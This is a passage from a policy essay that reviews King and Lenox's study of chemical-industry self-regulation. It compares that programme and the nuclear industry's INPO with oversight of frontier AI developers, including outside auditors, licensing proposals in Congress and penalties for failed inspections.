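A firm could therefore gain by joining without changing its practices. Suppose the reputation that comes with membership is worth 10 to a firm, and following the codes costs 6. A firm that follows them gains 4, while one that ignores them gains 10 if nobody finds out. If the association expels every cheat it catches, and an expelled firm loses the full 10, the association has to catch at least 60% of cheats to remove the gain from cheating. If it also announces the reason, and the firm loses another 5 as a result, catching 40% is enough. An association that never expels anyone gives firms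 no such reason to comply.

To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used a federal database in which larger manufacturing plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, a period that began before the programme did. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. A pound of a chemical so dangerous that companies must report a one-pound spill counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each facility's total was above or below their estimate of what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally release that year. Finally, they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

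The firms that joined tended to be larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known, judging by whether business students recognised their names. Olson's theory predicts this, since such firms have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members also polluted more than similar non-members.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. None of their tests showed members improving faster than non-members. The industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members began improving faster after the programme started, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

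The study has limits. Members may have reported their releases more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier, and the data did not cover accidents or the treatment of workers. It is still good evidence that a programme can have detailed rules, regular meetings and prominent members without making those members cleaner than their competitors.

The association's defenders told the Duke Chronicle that, by 2002, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the research he did with Lenox for helping to improve the programme.

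### Whether AI developers have what INPO had

| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Chemical companies (1990s) | Frontier developers (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between members | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Who checks | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Each company itself | Each company, plus evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Penalty for falling short | Bad ratings, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | None in practice | None that the Forum or the Seoul signatories have set |
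| State power behind the checks | An agency that can close a plant | None linked to the programme | Occasional intervention without fixed standards |

According to King's later summary, successful programmes use pressure from the state or campaigners to discipline members, have impartial judges of compliance, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. The Frontier Model Forum gives AI developers a place to negotiate, and embedded evaluators provide some impartial judgement of compliance. The main thing developers lack is a predictable penalty for a bad inspection.

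The American government delayed GPT-5.6, which showed that it can penalise a developer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, saw this as the clearest sign so far of a licensing system for frontier models. Nuclear operators knew that good ratings would keep the Nuclear Regulatory Commission away, but without a fixed standard, an AI developer can't be sure that a good report from METR will keep the government away. The threat of intervention therefore gives it less reason to behave well.

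Two proposals in Congress would bring AI closer to the nuclear arrangement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft from June under which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would license outside auditors to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate and whether it followed its own rules. The draft would not require developers to act on the auditors' findings, but a congressional aide said the final bill would. In July, the two legislators behind the draft introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*).

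These powers would be useful only if the people using them understood the technology. King and Lenox thought self-regulation needed sanctions from "informed outsiders", but the AI industry keeps hiring such people. Hashim lists several academics who left for Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2026, including Charles Jones, the economist who had estimated how much the United States should spend on AI safety. CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff, and its head resigned in July after three months in the job.

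Competition will be harder to change. Most American electric utilities had regional monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. An AI developer that stops to fix a problem can lose customers within weeks. An outside penalty is therefore more necessary for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators.

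An American law would still not cover developers in other countries. The nuclear industry faced this problem after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which damaged trust in reactors far from the Soviet Union. Three years later, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow to review each other's plants. Their agreement shows that rivals can accept inspections when they share a reputation. But no international regulator can close a plant that does badly in a review, so the association has to rely on persuasion and national governments.
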